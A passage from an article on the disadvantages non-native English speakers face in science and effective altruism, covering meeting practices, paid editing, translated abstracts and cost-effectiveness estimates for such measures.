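Gogloza advises managers to notice who takes up the time in meetings and to have a procedure that lets everyone contribute. Gogloza's advice to native speakers is to avoid slang, leave longer pauses and correct people's mistakes only when asked. Gogloza also recommends that they learn a foreign language, partly so that they know how it feels to be the less fluent person in the room.

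One forum member, a native speaker who had lived abroad, found it helpful when people spoke at 90% to 95% of their normal speed, used common words such as "building" instead of "venue", and named the subject before talking about it. Members disagreed about whether to use the same words when asked to repeat something. One recommended using exactly the same words, since the listener may only have needed to hear them more slowly. Another found that different words helped when the original ones were unfamiliar. The easiest solution is to ask the listener which they want.

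These tips come from personal experience, and nobody has measured their effect. They also depend on native speakers remembering to slow down, and in a discussion one non-Western interviewee described, they didn't keep it up. Non-native speakers could even end up with fewer contacts if such demands make native speakers avoid talking to them, as one Italian member feared.

Some measures take less effort. One native speaker considered adding a line to their conference profile inviting people to ask them to slow down. This would make asking less embarrassing, and the speaker wouldn't have to monitor every sentence when tired. In meetings, a chair can ask each person for their view in turn. A fixed procedure like this is more likely to last than a general promise to be considerate, though it could make someone who dreads speaking more anxious.

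### Who pays for the editing?

Many scientists already get help with their English, but some get much less than others. Amano and colleagues found that most groups of non-native speakers had someone check the English in at least three-quarters of their papers. Researchers from countries with moderate English proficiency tended to ask for this as a favour, while Japanese researchers tended to pay. Researchers from Nepal and Bangladesh, where incomes and average English proficiency are both low, did neither for most of their papers. Free editing would probably help them most, since they seem to have the least access to paid services or colleagues willing to help.

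In the experiment by Feld and colleagues, about six hours of editing raised a paper's estimated chance of acceptance by 8.4 percentage points. At that rate, a free editing service would need about 71 hours of editing for each additional acceptance, which would cost roughly $3,600 at $50 an hour. Editing only the worst-written papers might cost less per acceptance if those papers gain the most.

Grant applications are different because the budget is usually fixed. If a funder edits everyone's proposals, some applicants will win money that others would have received. The editing is fairer to people who can't afford an editor, but it does more good overall only if the funder chooses better projects as a result.

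Journals can also publish abstracts in several languages, as Amano and colleagues did with their paper. This helps readers more than it helps authors. Non-native speakers already spend more effort than native speakers on sharing their research in several languages, so a journal that requires translated abstracts without paying for the translation may add to their work.

### Is it worth the money?

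Effective altruists compare charities by how much good each dollar does, so they have to weigh spending on language against other uses of the money. If a malaria charity could save a life for $5,000, the $950,000 that Open Philanthropy spent on translation could have saved 190 people. Translation might still have been the better choice if it led a few talented people to useful careers, but Open Philanthropy would need to follow up with readers of the translations to find out. The case for funding another large programme is weak until someone measures what this one achieved.

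Cheap changes to selection are much easier to justify. Suppose a funder hiring a grantmaker gives 40 finalists a written test, and a colleague spends half an hour marking each one without seeing the name. The marking takes 20 hours, or $1,000 at $50 an hour. If the new grantmaker will direct $10 million a year, the test pays for itself if it improves the value of the first year's grants by 0.01%. It could do that without helping non-native speakers, because choosing a better grantmaker of any background would improve the grants.
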